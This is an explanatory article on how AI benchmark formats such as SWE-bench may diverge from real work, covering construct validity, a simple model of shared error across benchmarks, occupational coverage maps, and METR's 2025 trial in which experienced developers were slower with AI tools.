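# AI benchmark formats and how well AI performs on real work

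## What a benchmark format is and how many benchmarks can err together

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers consult them, and governments and safety researchers use them to gauge what the newest systems can do. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to the 1960s, when buyers ran the same program on several computers to decide which to buy. In the 1980s, IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA brought the idea to speech recognition and machine translation, where every team got the same data and a referee scored every entry in the same way.

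A benchmark has a subject, such as programming or medicine, and a format, meaning the length of its tasks, the completeness of their instructions, the amount of interaction they involve and the method of grading. Benchmarks on different subjects often share a format of short tasks with full instructions, no interaction and automated grading. Much paid work, by contrast, has vague goals, relevant information in several places, other people who have a say, and no clean test of success. If that difference distorts scores in the same direction every time, many good results can mislead almost as badly as one. A 2025 trial by the research organisation METR gives this concern some support. Experienced programmers in the trial took longer with AI tools than without them, while scores on coding benchmarks were rising fast.

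### The same bug as a test and as a job

SymPy is a free Python library for algebra. A user reported that its kernS function, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The report contained only the failing lines and the error message. It became a task in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from 2,294 such reports ("issues") in twelve open-source projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had checked by hand, and it uses the kernS crash as its example of a sound task.

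The instruction is the text of the user's report. The files are a snapshot of SymPy's code from just before the fix. Across SWE-bench, these snapshots average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the human fix edits an average of about 33 lines. A scaffold, the software that supplies tools, memory and standing instructions, makes the model an agent that can act over many steps. Tests hidden from the agent then check its fix. At least one of them fails on the old code and must pass on the new code. In this task, that test is a single added line, which checks that kernS returns the right expression for the input in the report. Other tests passed before the fix and must still pass, so a repair that breaks something else does not count. If all the tests pass, the task counts as resolved without anyone reviewing the code, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

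A benchmark score measures the model and the scaffold together. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier subset of SWE-bench tasks, depending on the scaffold. The effect is smaller for later models. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that SWE-bench Verified scores differ between scaffolds by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

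A volunteer who takes on the same SymPy bug has more to do. The right-hand column below follows the project's contributor guide, *Development Workflow Process*.

| | In the benchmark | In the SymPy project |
|---|---|---|
| Length | By estimate, under an hour for an experienced engineer in more than 90% of Verified tasks | The fix, a regression test, a commit message, a release note, and as many rounds of review as it takes |
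| Instructions | The report, which annotators judged clear enough to grade against | The report; if the right fix is unclear, the contributor asks under the issue or on the mailing list |
| Context | A frozen copy of the code | Code that others keep changing, and any earlier discussion |
| Other people | None | Reviewers, and anyone who objects |
| Judge | Hidden tests taken from the original fix | The project's whole test suite, the contributor's new tests, and at least one other person |

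Under SymPy's review rules, nobody may merge a change while someone still objects to it, according to the project's wiki page *Pushing patches*.

Much of the right-hand column is routine, and a current agent can write a release note. The harder difference is that somebody has to decide what counts as fixed. This is obvious for the kernS crash, but it was far from obvious in another SWE-bench task that OpenAI describes, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user had noticed that a setting called "copy" had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The eventual fix retired the setting and added a warning, whose wording the contributors agreed on in discussion. The hidden test passes only if the agent's code issues that warning word for word, and the agent cannot read the discussion. OpenAI's annotators flagged 38.3% of the tasks they reviewed as underspecified, and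 OpenAI left those out of the Verified subset. That is the right choice for a test, because a program can't fairly grade an answer while the question is still open, but it also excludes the part of real work in which people find out what they want.

Designers of other benchmarks filter tasks in the same way. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes what makes a good task for Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a command line. The task should be something a professional gets paid to do. A program must be able to check the result, the description must be unambiguous, and the task must not depend on live outside services. Bercovich would reject "make this game more fun" because the grading would be subjective. These rules are sensible, and careful designers who follow them will independently arrive at much the same format.

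Epoch AI defends the setup of SWE-bench Verified as realistic because the model receives the code and the issue, as a maintainer would. This is a fair description of how the job starts, but less so of how it ends. Jimenez and colleagues themselves said that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable work, because generated code is often less thorough, efficient or readable than a person's. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has new tasks but the same format. OpenAI later reported that the leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

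### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is the attribute a test is supposed to measure, and a test has construct validity if it does measure that attribute. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits the formal version of this idea to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. They needed it because nobody can check a personality test against a direct measurement of someone's personality. Nobody can check a benchmark for "coding ability" or "reasoning" that way either.

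Direct proof of validity is unavailable, so it has to be judged from several kinds of evidence. The questions in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of language-model benchmarks, include whether the tasks cover every important aspect of the construct (content validity), whether scores agree with tests of similar things (convergent validity), and whether they diverge from tests of different things (discriminant validity). Getting the same result twice is much weaker evidence, because a benchmark can reproduce its score while missing the same part of the construct every time (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

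Raji and colleagues made this complaint about AI benchmarks in general. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They compared that museum to two famous benchmarks, ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its makers presented as a measure of general language understanding. GLUE's makers stressed the diversity of the tasks, which they had selected from thirty proposals by colleagues, partly on practical grounds such as licensing. But every task involved classifying a single sentence or a pair of sentences, so an average GLUE score covered only one format. Raji and colleagues wrote that the remedy is "not to add more rooms". They wanted benchmarks with a narrow, stated purpose,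 and other methods, such as close analysis of errors, for broader questions.

The position paper bases its argument on how people built and advertised the datasets, and does not estimate how far scores differ from performance in use. Simple arithmetic can explain why adding more benchmarks fails to help, which the paper does not explain exactly.

### Why averaging does not remove a shared error

Suppose that a system's score on benchmark number *i* has three parts:

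score_i = usefulness + F + e_i

Usefulness is what the reader of the score wants to know. F is the error that comes from the format, and it is the same for every benchmark with that format. The term e_i is the error peculiar to one benchmark: an odd choice of topics, some broken tests, luck. Let s_F and s_e be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of these errors, and suppose that the peculiar errors are independent of F and of one another. Averaging *n* benchmarks lets the peculiar errors cancel, while F passes into the average untouched. The variance of the remaining error is

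s_F² + s_e²/n

If the error shared by benchmarks of the same format and the error specific to each benchmark both have a standard deviation of 10 points, one benchmark has a typical error of √(100 + 100), or about 14.1 points. The average of 25 benchmarks has a typical error of √(100 + 4), or about 10.2 points. With a thousand benchmarks, it would still be slightly more than 10.

The average also looks far more reliable than it is. The twenty-five scores differ from one another only through their individual errors, so they scatter by about 10 points, and the textbook formula gives the average an uncertainty of 10/√25, or 2 points. The real uncertainty is five times as large. Adding a second format helps much more than adding more tests in the old one. If two benchmarks have formats that err independently, and each has a 10-point format error and a 10-point individual error, their average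 has a typical error of √(200/2), or exactly 10 points, which is slightly smaller than the error of the twenty-five-benchmark average.

These figures are illustrative. A real score might be the percentage of bugs resolved, while real usefulness might be measured in hours saved or work that a client accepts, so the two have no common unit. Even when both are percentages, they can mean different things. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's remark that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom may want 99%. The result also depends on the assumption that the two errors are equal. If s_F is 2 points and s_e is still 10, using twenty-five benchmarks instead of one cuts the typical error from 10.2 to 2.8, so adding benchmarks helps a great deal. How much it helps in practice depends on the size of the format error, which has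 to be measured.

Agreement among benchmarks does not rule out an error they all share. A forum post, *A benchmark is a sensor*, fits many benchmarks to a single scale of capability and treats the leftover scatter of each as its noise. In this toy model, a score of 50% on the hardest private problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, locates a system on the scale to within about 0.75 points. A score of 95% locates it only to within about 4, because the test is close to saturation and hardly separates the best systems. This is a reasonable way to estimate errors specific to one benchmark, but an error that all the benchmarks share leaves no scatter and becomes part of the capability scale itself. Convergent validity has the same weakness. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant checks to fifty-six benchmarks. Such checks can expose a test that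 measures something other than its label, but two tests may agree because they measure the same ability or because they have the same format. Only a comparison with something outside the format can separate the two explanations.

### Level, ranking and trend

People use scores to judge how good a system is (the level), which of two systems is better (the ranking), and how fast systems improve (the trend). In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) make a similar distinction based on who uses the evaluation. Engineers watch for movement in the score to check whether a change has damaged their model, while customers want a ranking. Judging where the whole field stands requires the level, and El Filali and Bedar consider that kind of evaluation the most fragile.

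A format error can make one of these readings wrong without affecting the others. Suppose last year's system should score 30 points and two new ones, A and B, should score 40 and 45. If the format adds 15 points to each, the scores are 45, 55 and 60. Every level is wrong, but the order and the gains are correct. If the error instead grows from 5 points last year to 20 this year, the scores are 35, 60 and 65. A then appears to have gained 25 points when the true gain is 10, but B still correctly ranks above A. The ranking of A and B can be wrong only if the error differs between them. For example, if the format adds 20 points to A and 10 to B, A wins by 60 to 55.

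The error in benchmark scores could realistically grow. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, observe that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, and that some evaluation platforms now double as training platforms. A developer that trained harder on such tasks than its rivals would also distort the ranking. Still, a flawed score can be good enough to rank systems. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, acknowledges that a composite score may rank models by overall safety even where it cannot support a claim about any one component.

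### When the format makes systems look worse

F can also be negative, in which case a whole family of benchmarks understates what a system can do. The usual cause is weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to get a model's best performance. An evaluator with hundreds of tasks to run cannot spend much on each. Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with two experiments. In one, Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler for about $20,000. In the other, which Kapoor and colleagues ran themselves, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. People had to step in five times during the App Store run, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of where its login details were. Designers of an automatic benchmark would have had to work around the first four obstacles or count them against the agent. The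 app also went on sale with a sound switch that did nothing. The experiment was a single run, so it shows that the task is possible but gives little evidence of how often an agent would succeed.

Some errors that make scores too low are specific to one benchmark or one laboratory, and averaging across benchmarks reduces their effect. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a rented Google cloud cluster, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors that mostly had nothing to do with the model. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on the Verified subset, partly because the subset is easier. OpenAI compared tasks of equal difficulty and showed that removing impossible tasks also raised the score. Averaging doesn't correct for a bare scaffold or a small budget used across a whole suite, because these lower all the scores together. Complete instructions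 may be raising those same scores, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which effect is larger.

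## What existing benchmarks ask and how they grade

An error caused by a shared format matters only if benchmarks do share a format, and SWE-bench alone can't show whether they do. One large review counted how academic benchmarks pose questions and score answers, and two later projects matched benchmark tasks to US occupations. These studies give good evidence that grading was fairly uniform up to 2024 and that benchmarks cover a narrow range of jobs. They give much less evidence about task length, instructions and interaction.

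### How 445 benchmarks pose and score their questions

*Measuring what Matters* reviews 445 papers that each introduced a new benchmark, or substantially changed an old one, and reported how language models performed on it. They came from an initial pool of 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed the pool to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic papers, which left 522, and 29 specialists read those and kept 445.

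The specialists answered the same questions about every paper. Second readers repeated the exercise for 46 papers and agreed with the first only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between categories mean little. The differences in scoring methods are not small:

| Scoring method | Benchmarks that use it at all | Benchmarks that use nothing else |
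|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit against a stored answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Model judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Answer formats varied more. Free responses appeared in 46.4% of the benchmarks, multiple choice in 40.0%, answers of a few words in 38.5%, and structured output, such as the data format JSON, in 21.1%. The review warns that a model can produce the right answer and still fail a structured-output task because of formatting. Its score then understates its ability.

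Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. One example it gives is writing a database query from a plain-language request, which is a small piece of real work. By comparison, 40.7% used tasks that researchers had made up, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe, and 36.9% used stand-ins for real tasks, such as exam questions.

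Questions borrowed from human exams can have a hidden bias. The American mathematics exam AIME forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore does not predict how well it would do with larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

The review makes eight recommendations. Designers should define what they want to measure, measure only that, sample tasks representatively, admit the limits of reused data, check for contamination, use statistical tests, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Most of this is good advice for making a single benchmark more accurate, since only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. But a designer could follow nearly all of it and still produce a short, fully specified test with an answer key. The recommendations most relevant to format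 are to sample tasks representatively and to justify a benchmark by its real-world uses. About half the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of validity, and 31.2% compared their test with a more realistic setting.

The review is strong evidence about grading for the period it covers, which ends in 2024. It includes only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Its main counts also don't sort benchmarks by task length or by how complete their instructions are.

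### Which jobs the tasks come from

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) looked only at agent benchmarks. They gathered 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and matched them to O*NET, a US government database that divides occupations into tasks and activities. Many of the larger benchmarks contain very similar tasks, so they sampled in batches of five until new batches added almost no new jobs or skills, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then used each task's instructions and the list of categories to pick every job and skill involved. Two people checked a sample of 90, and they and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

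The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a job family that makes up 7.6% of US employment by Wang and colleagues' count. Neither the number of workers nor their pay explains this pattern well. Management is among the most valuable job families when the researchers multiply workers by salaries, but only 1.4% of the examples cover it. Few examples cover personal care, where pay is low.

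Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. Their tasks concentrate on "getting information" and "working with computers", which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Very few tasks involve interacting with other people, though most jobs require it. This is partly due to the format, since a test that involves nobody else can't include negotiation or persuasion.

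Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* applies the same method to a different selection. Mercor sells evaluation and training data to AI laboratories and other companies. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced a $750 million investment to expand that business. Mercor therefore profits if customers believe that existing tests miss most work. However, it publishes its selection rules and their weaknesses.

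The map uses 29 benchmarks that test agents on commercially realistic tasks and that the best models have not yet saturated. A model tagged each benchmark prompt with the O*NET tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Of 923 occupations, 208 have at least one covered task, and six of the 22 job families have no covered tasks. Mercor used another group's model-derived estimates of how long workers spend on each task to conclude that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

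The 90% figure includes physical jobs listed in O*NET, so the hours of roofers and cooks count as untested work even though nobody expects a software agent to do most of it. Mercor calls the results provisional and also warns that any incomplete list of benchmarks understates coverage, and that leaving out saturated tests may hide work that models already do easily.

The two maps disagree sharply in places. In this table, the middle two columns come from Wang and colleagues and the last from Mercor.

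| Job family | Work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples | Occupations with a covered task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |

Law is almost absent from Wang and colleagues' map but well covered in Mercor's, mainly because the two count different things. Wang and colleagues count examples, so programming outweighs everything else. Mercor checks only whether five prompts exist, and it capped the number of benchmarks per job family so that software and research tests wouldn't dominate. Its list also includes its own APEX tests, some of which cover corporate law.

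The two studies also differ on how benchmark coverage relates to wages. Mercor finds that benchmarks are more likely to cover a task if its occupation has a large total wage bill, even after controlling for the task's exposure to AI. Lawyers' tasks have heavy coverage, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks have almost none. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' findings if most benchmarking effort goes to programming and much of the rest goes to large, well-paid occupations.

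Both maps omit tasks that are missing from O*NET, so those tasks don't show up as untested. Stanford researchers interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks that the database lacks, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026).

More importantly, a match shows only that a prompt concerns some part of a job. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many benchmarks use simplified versions of work that leave out context and steps. For example, one of the O*NET tasks for lawyers is advising clients about business transactions. Five written questions on the subject would be enough to mark the task as covered on Mercor's map, even if none involved a client.

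### Why easy grading selects the tasks

Few benchmarks test management, even though it is 88% digital and pays well. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers favour fields where they can state a task easily and check the result automatically. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares this to searching under a streetlight. Benchmarks have to run quickly, regularly and without people, which restricts them to clean tasks with a definite end.

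If a benchmark has 500 tasks, each new model attempts every task three times, and an expert needs half an hour to judge each result, then grading one model takes 750 hours of expert time. A program can grade each new model's results overnight.

Easy grading also makes a task easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A program that can grade a benchmark can often serve as that checker. The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turns this into a general claim that a task is as easy to train on as it is to verify. The best tasks have five properties:

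- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one takes seconds
- many can be checked at once
- the check tracks real quality closely
- solutions can be ranked by how good they are

Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four.

If this is right, laboratories progress fastest on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Scores could then rise faster than usefulness even if no laboratory trained on a benchmark's own questions.

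The argument is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Wei generalises from the history of the field, and Wang and colleagues did not rate their tasks by how easy they are to check. Commercial demand could also explain much of the focus on programming. Epoch AI notes that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs that pay roughly half as much. The neglect of management is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation.

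Training on easily checked tasks may also improve performance elsewhere. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably didn't train them on. On MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild large software packages from scratch, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Those tasks have clear answers, though, and Epoch AI considers it an open question how far the gains extend to work that is harder to check.

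### Newer formats and what they leave unchanged

Wei points out that a designer can make a task easier to grade by doing the hard part in advance, which means writing an answer key or a good set of software tests. Several benchmarks since 2025 do this for professional work. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes APEX-1, released in September 2025, which has 400 tasks from investment banking, consulting, corporate law and primary care. The answers are open-ended documents. Experts write a list of criteria for each task, and a model judge checks the answer against them one by one.

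Grading against a list of criteria differs substantially from exact matching, but it keeps the link between testing and training. Developers can use the same list to grade a legal memo and to reward a model for writing one. Foody says that Mercor uses the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure in its work for laboratories and for other companies.

Benchmarks have become more varied in task length, context and grading. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, three tests of professional and freelance work. The average task takes a person between two and 29 hours, depending on the benchmark, and experts grade the results in two of the three. APEX-Agents also mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones. All three still give the agent a single fixed prompt and grade its output, without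 letting it ask questions or respond to feedback.

Some benchmarks deliberately give incomplete instructions. *DAYJOB* (2026), from Surge AI, which like Mercor sells training data, has 50 simulated tax assignments with 1,789 files, including incomplete requests and conflicting records. In one example, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An agent correctly found that both dates met the residence requirement for a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of gains. But it did not mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale was delayed. Complete instructions would have included a question about this deadline. Even so, someone had to decide in advance that the deadline mattered, so the task is still tidier than a case where nobody yet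 knows what the client has overlooked.

Andon Café goes further than any of these by having an AI agent own and run a real café. Epoch AI expects more such experiments, perhaps as repeated case studies rather than conventional benchmarks. It also wrote in August 2026 that most benchmarking to date had used fairly narrow tasks. Benchmarks no longer all share one format, but complete instructions and a single attempt without feedback remain common, even among the newer ones.

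Covering more jobs would not change this. GDPval covers 44 occupations but supplies all the necessary information with each task, so its instructions are as tidy as those of a coding test. DAYJOB covers only tax work, with much messier assignments. If a company filled every square of Mercor's map with short, fully specified questions, any error that comes from the format would remain.

Narrow coverage may also matter less than the maps suggest. Epoch AI finds that scores on different subjects correlate strongly, so a model's scores in tested jobs may predict its scores in untested ones fairly well. But that prediction only covers scores on similar tests, and their shared format could explain part of the correlation. Errors caused by format are easier to isolate in programming, which has more benchmarks than almost any other kind of work. If high coding scores don't translate into useful help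 for programmers, a shortage of coding tests is probably not the reason.

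## The 2025 randomized trial with experienced developers

In the first half of 2025, METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from their own work and let them use AI on about half of the tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The programmers thought AI had cut the time by 20%. Most of them used models that were among the best available and scored well on coding benchmarks. The trial is therefore a clear case of models scoring well without being as useful as people expected, but it provides much weaker evidence about the cause.

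### The developers and their tasks

METR recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects, including scikit-learn, Transformers (a popular library for running AI models), and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were, on average, about ten years old and 1.1 million lines long. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

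Each developer listed bugs, new features and other work that they wanted to do for the project anyway. METR asked them to break up anything longer than two hours where they could. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. One task was to fix a text tool in the JavaScript library stdlib that counted every extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

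Someone with an AI tool might split one job into three or write longer code, and so appear to get more done. In this trial, the developers settled the list of tasks before they knew which ones would involve AI, so the number of tasks could not inflate the result.

On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. The usual models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, developers could use a search engine but not generative AI, including language-model autocomplete. METR checked a sample of screen recordings and found that developers used no AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 tasks where it was prohibited.

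### How METR measured time and estimated the effect

The developers submitted each finished task as a pull request, a proposed change that another contributor usually reviews before the project accepts it. They reported how long they actively worked before the review and how long they spent on changes afterwards, excluding time spent waiting for a reviewer. Each task therefore required code that the project would accept, which is a higher standard than passing a set of tests.

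To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to all the tasks:

log(T) = α + β × AI + δ × log(F) + error

T is the time a task took. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, which serves as a measure of difficulty. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19% more time.

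Random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A simple comparison of average completion times gives a slowdown of 34%. Using the forecasts in the equation to adjust for task difficulty reduces the estimate to 19%.

### What the developers believed

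The developers completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to severe. Before the result was known, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts also predicted how AI would affect completion time, and were paid for accuracy. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes an hour without AI.

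| Estimate | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 46 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 48 |
| Measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 71 (61 to 83) |

So a task that takes an hour without AI takes about 71 minutes with it, while a developer who gives the average answer may believe it took 48. But the developers logged their own hours, so they may instead have known that the task took 71 minutes and thought it would have taken 89 without AI, which is also a saving of 20%. Nobody does the same task twice, so ordinary experience never corrects that estimate.

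The developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some sense of where AI would help, since they were no slower with it on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time.

In a post on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) described the gap between what developers believed and what it measured as a firmer finding than the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero but stays far from a 20% time saving. METR considered making the overestimate its headline, but chose the slowdown because it trusted the measurement and thought it would be misleading to leave out a result that conflicted with its own research on rapid AI progress.

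If programmers overestimate AI's help by this much, asking them is not a reliable way to check whether a high coding benchmark score means real help. Their reports can agree with the benchmark while both are wrong.

### Why the tasks took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five, unclear or no evidence for ten, and evidence against six. They call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

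Labellers went through 143 hours of screen recordings and noted what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. The usable part covers 84 hours and 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They were also idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%, or roughly six and three minutes of a 71-minute task. The labellers started with the shortest videos, so these shares may not hold for longer tasks.

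Developers reviewed Cursor's suggestions but accepted fewer than 44% of them. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and wrote the solution by hand. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

The developers' knowledge of their projects also seems to have mattered. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best and on those they could do from memory. If you already know the fix, explaining it to a model can take longer than typing it. The developers were more positive about using AI for unfamiliar work. One who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change, thought AI had saved three hours, though the trial gives reason to doubt such estimates.

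The size of the projects is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker. Developers reported that the tools performed poorly on large files and sometimes edited unrelated parts of them. Nearly all the projects were large, though, so the evidence comes mainly from interviews and earlier research.

Large, old projects also have many unwritten rules. One developer described a line of code that had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an unusual case. The maintainers knew this from their users' data, but the model lacked that information. Another developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't put changes in the right place.

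None of this explains why developers kept using AI when they were free not to. Becker and colleagues attribute this to over-optimism. Developers who expect AI to save time, and still believe afterwards that it did, have no reason to stop. They may also have valued something other than speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial.

Developers may also have been slower with AI because they did more on each task. They wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily more useful. Developers who said that AI had made their tasks grow were also slowed down less than the others, when we would expect the opposite if this explanation were right.

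Only some of these causes concern the format of benchmarks. Benchmarks with complete instructions leave out unwritten rules, and those whose tests ignore code quality leave out the need to clean up code. The developers' expertise is unrelated to format, since it made them fast without making the AI any worse.

### Objections to the trial

The trial had only sixteen developers, but it randomized individual tasks, which gives the comparison more statistical power than that number suggests. Tasks by the same person tend to be similar, however, and when Becker and colleagues allowed for this by resampling developers as well as tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. The main interval starts at only 2%, so it would not have to widen much to include zero. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so a few extreme cases don't account for the average. An economist has replicated the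 statistics, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), but the sample is still the same sixteen people. The trial is good evidence that AI did not save these developers anything like 40% of their time, but it is weaker evidence that AI slowed them down and little evidence about programmers in general.

The developers reported their own times, but on tasks with usable recordings, these times give nearly the same slowdown (24%) as the length of the video (25%). About 12% of the tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the trial, so Becker and colleagues filled in the average time for changes after review. To test extreme cases, they also assumed an hour of such changes for unreviewed tasks in one group and none in the other. The slowdown was still between 14% and 23%, whichever group got the hour.

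The developers were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush. This would produce a slowdown only if it made them dawdle more when they had AI. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk about the trial, lead author Becker (2025) said the recordings had not persuaded him that this happened. The extra idle time with AI leaves some room for doubt.

Lack of practice is a more serious worry, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Yet the slowdown was similar for those who had, and it was also similar after Becker and colleagues excluded each developer's first eight AI tasks. It did not shrink clearly over the first 50 hours of use. Beyond 50 hours, AI appeared to save about 25%, but all of that data came from one person. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for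 more than 100 hours before the trial. That developer was slower with AI, and including their tasks brings the estimate for heavy users to about zero. The trial therefore gives no sign that a few dozen hours of practice would have reversed the result, but it had too few heavy users to show the effect of several hundred hours.

Recruitment could also have biased the result. People who rely heavily on AI may have stayed away because they would have to give it up for half of their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that the restriction would discourage them from joining a future study.

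The models are now old, since the developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025. METR (2026) considers it likely that later tools speed such developers up, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about whether to use AI today. The models' age matters less for interpreting benchmark scores, because the trial's result should be compared with the same models' scores. METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, succeeded on half of the tasks in METR's test suite that take a skilled person about an hour. Many of the tasks in the trial were about that long.

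### Company experiments that found gains

The trial also at first seems to conflict with much larger experiments. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot. The experiments took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was mainly an autocomplete tool that suggested code as people typed. The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

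| Company | Developers | Dates | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | | | +26.1% | 10.3 |

These figures are noisy despite the large number of people. Developers at Microsoft completed fewer than one pull request a week on average, and many weeks had none. Uptake was also low. Only 8.5% of those with access at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminders in February 2023 to raise the share to 42.5%.

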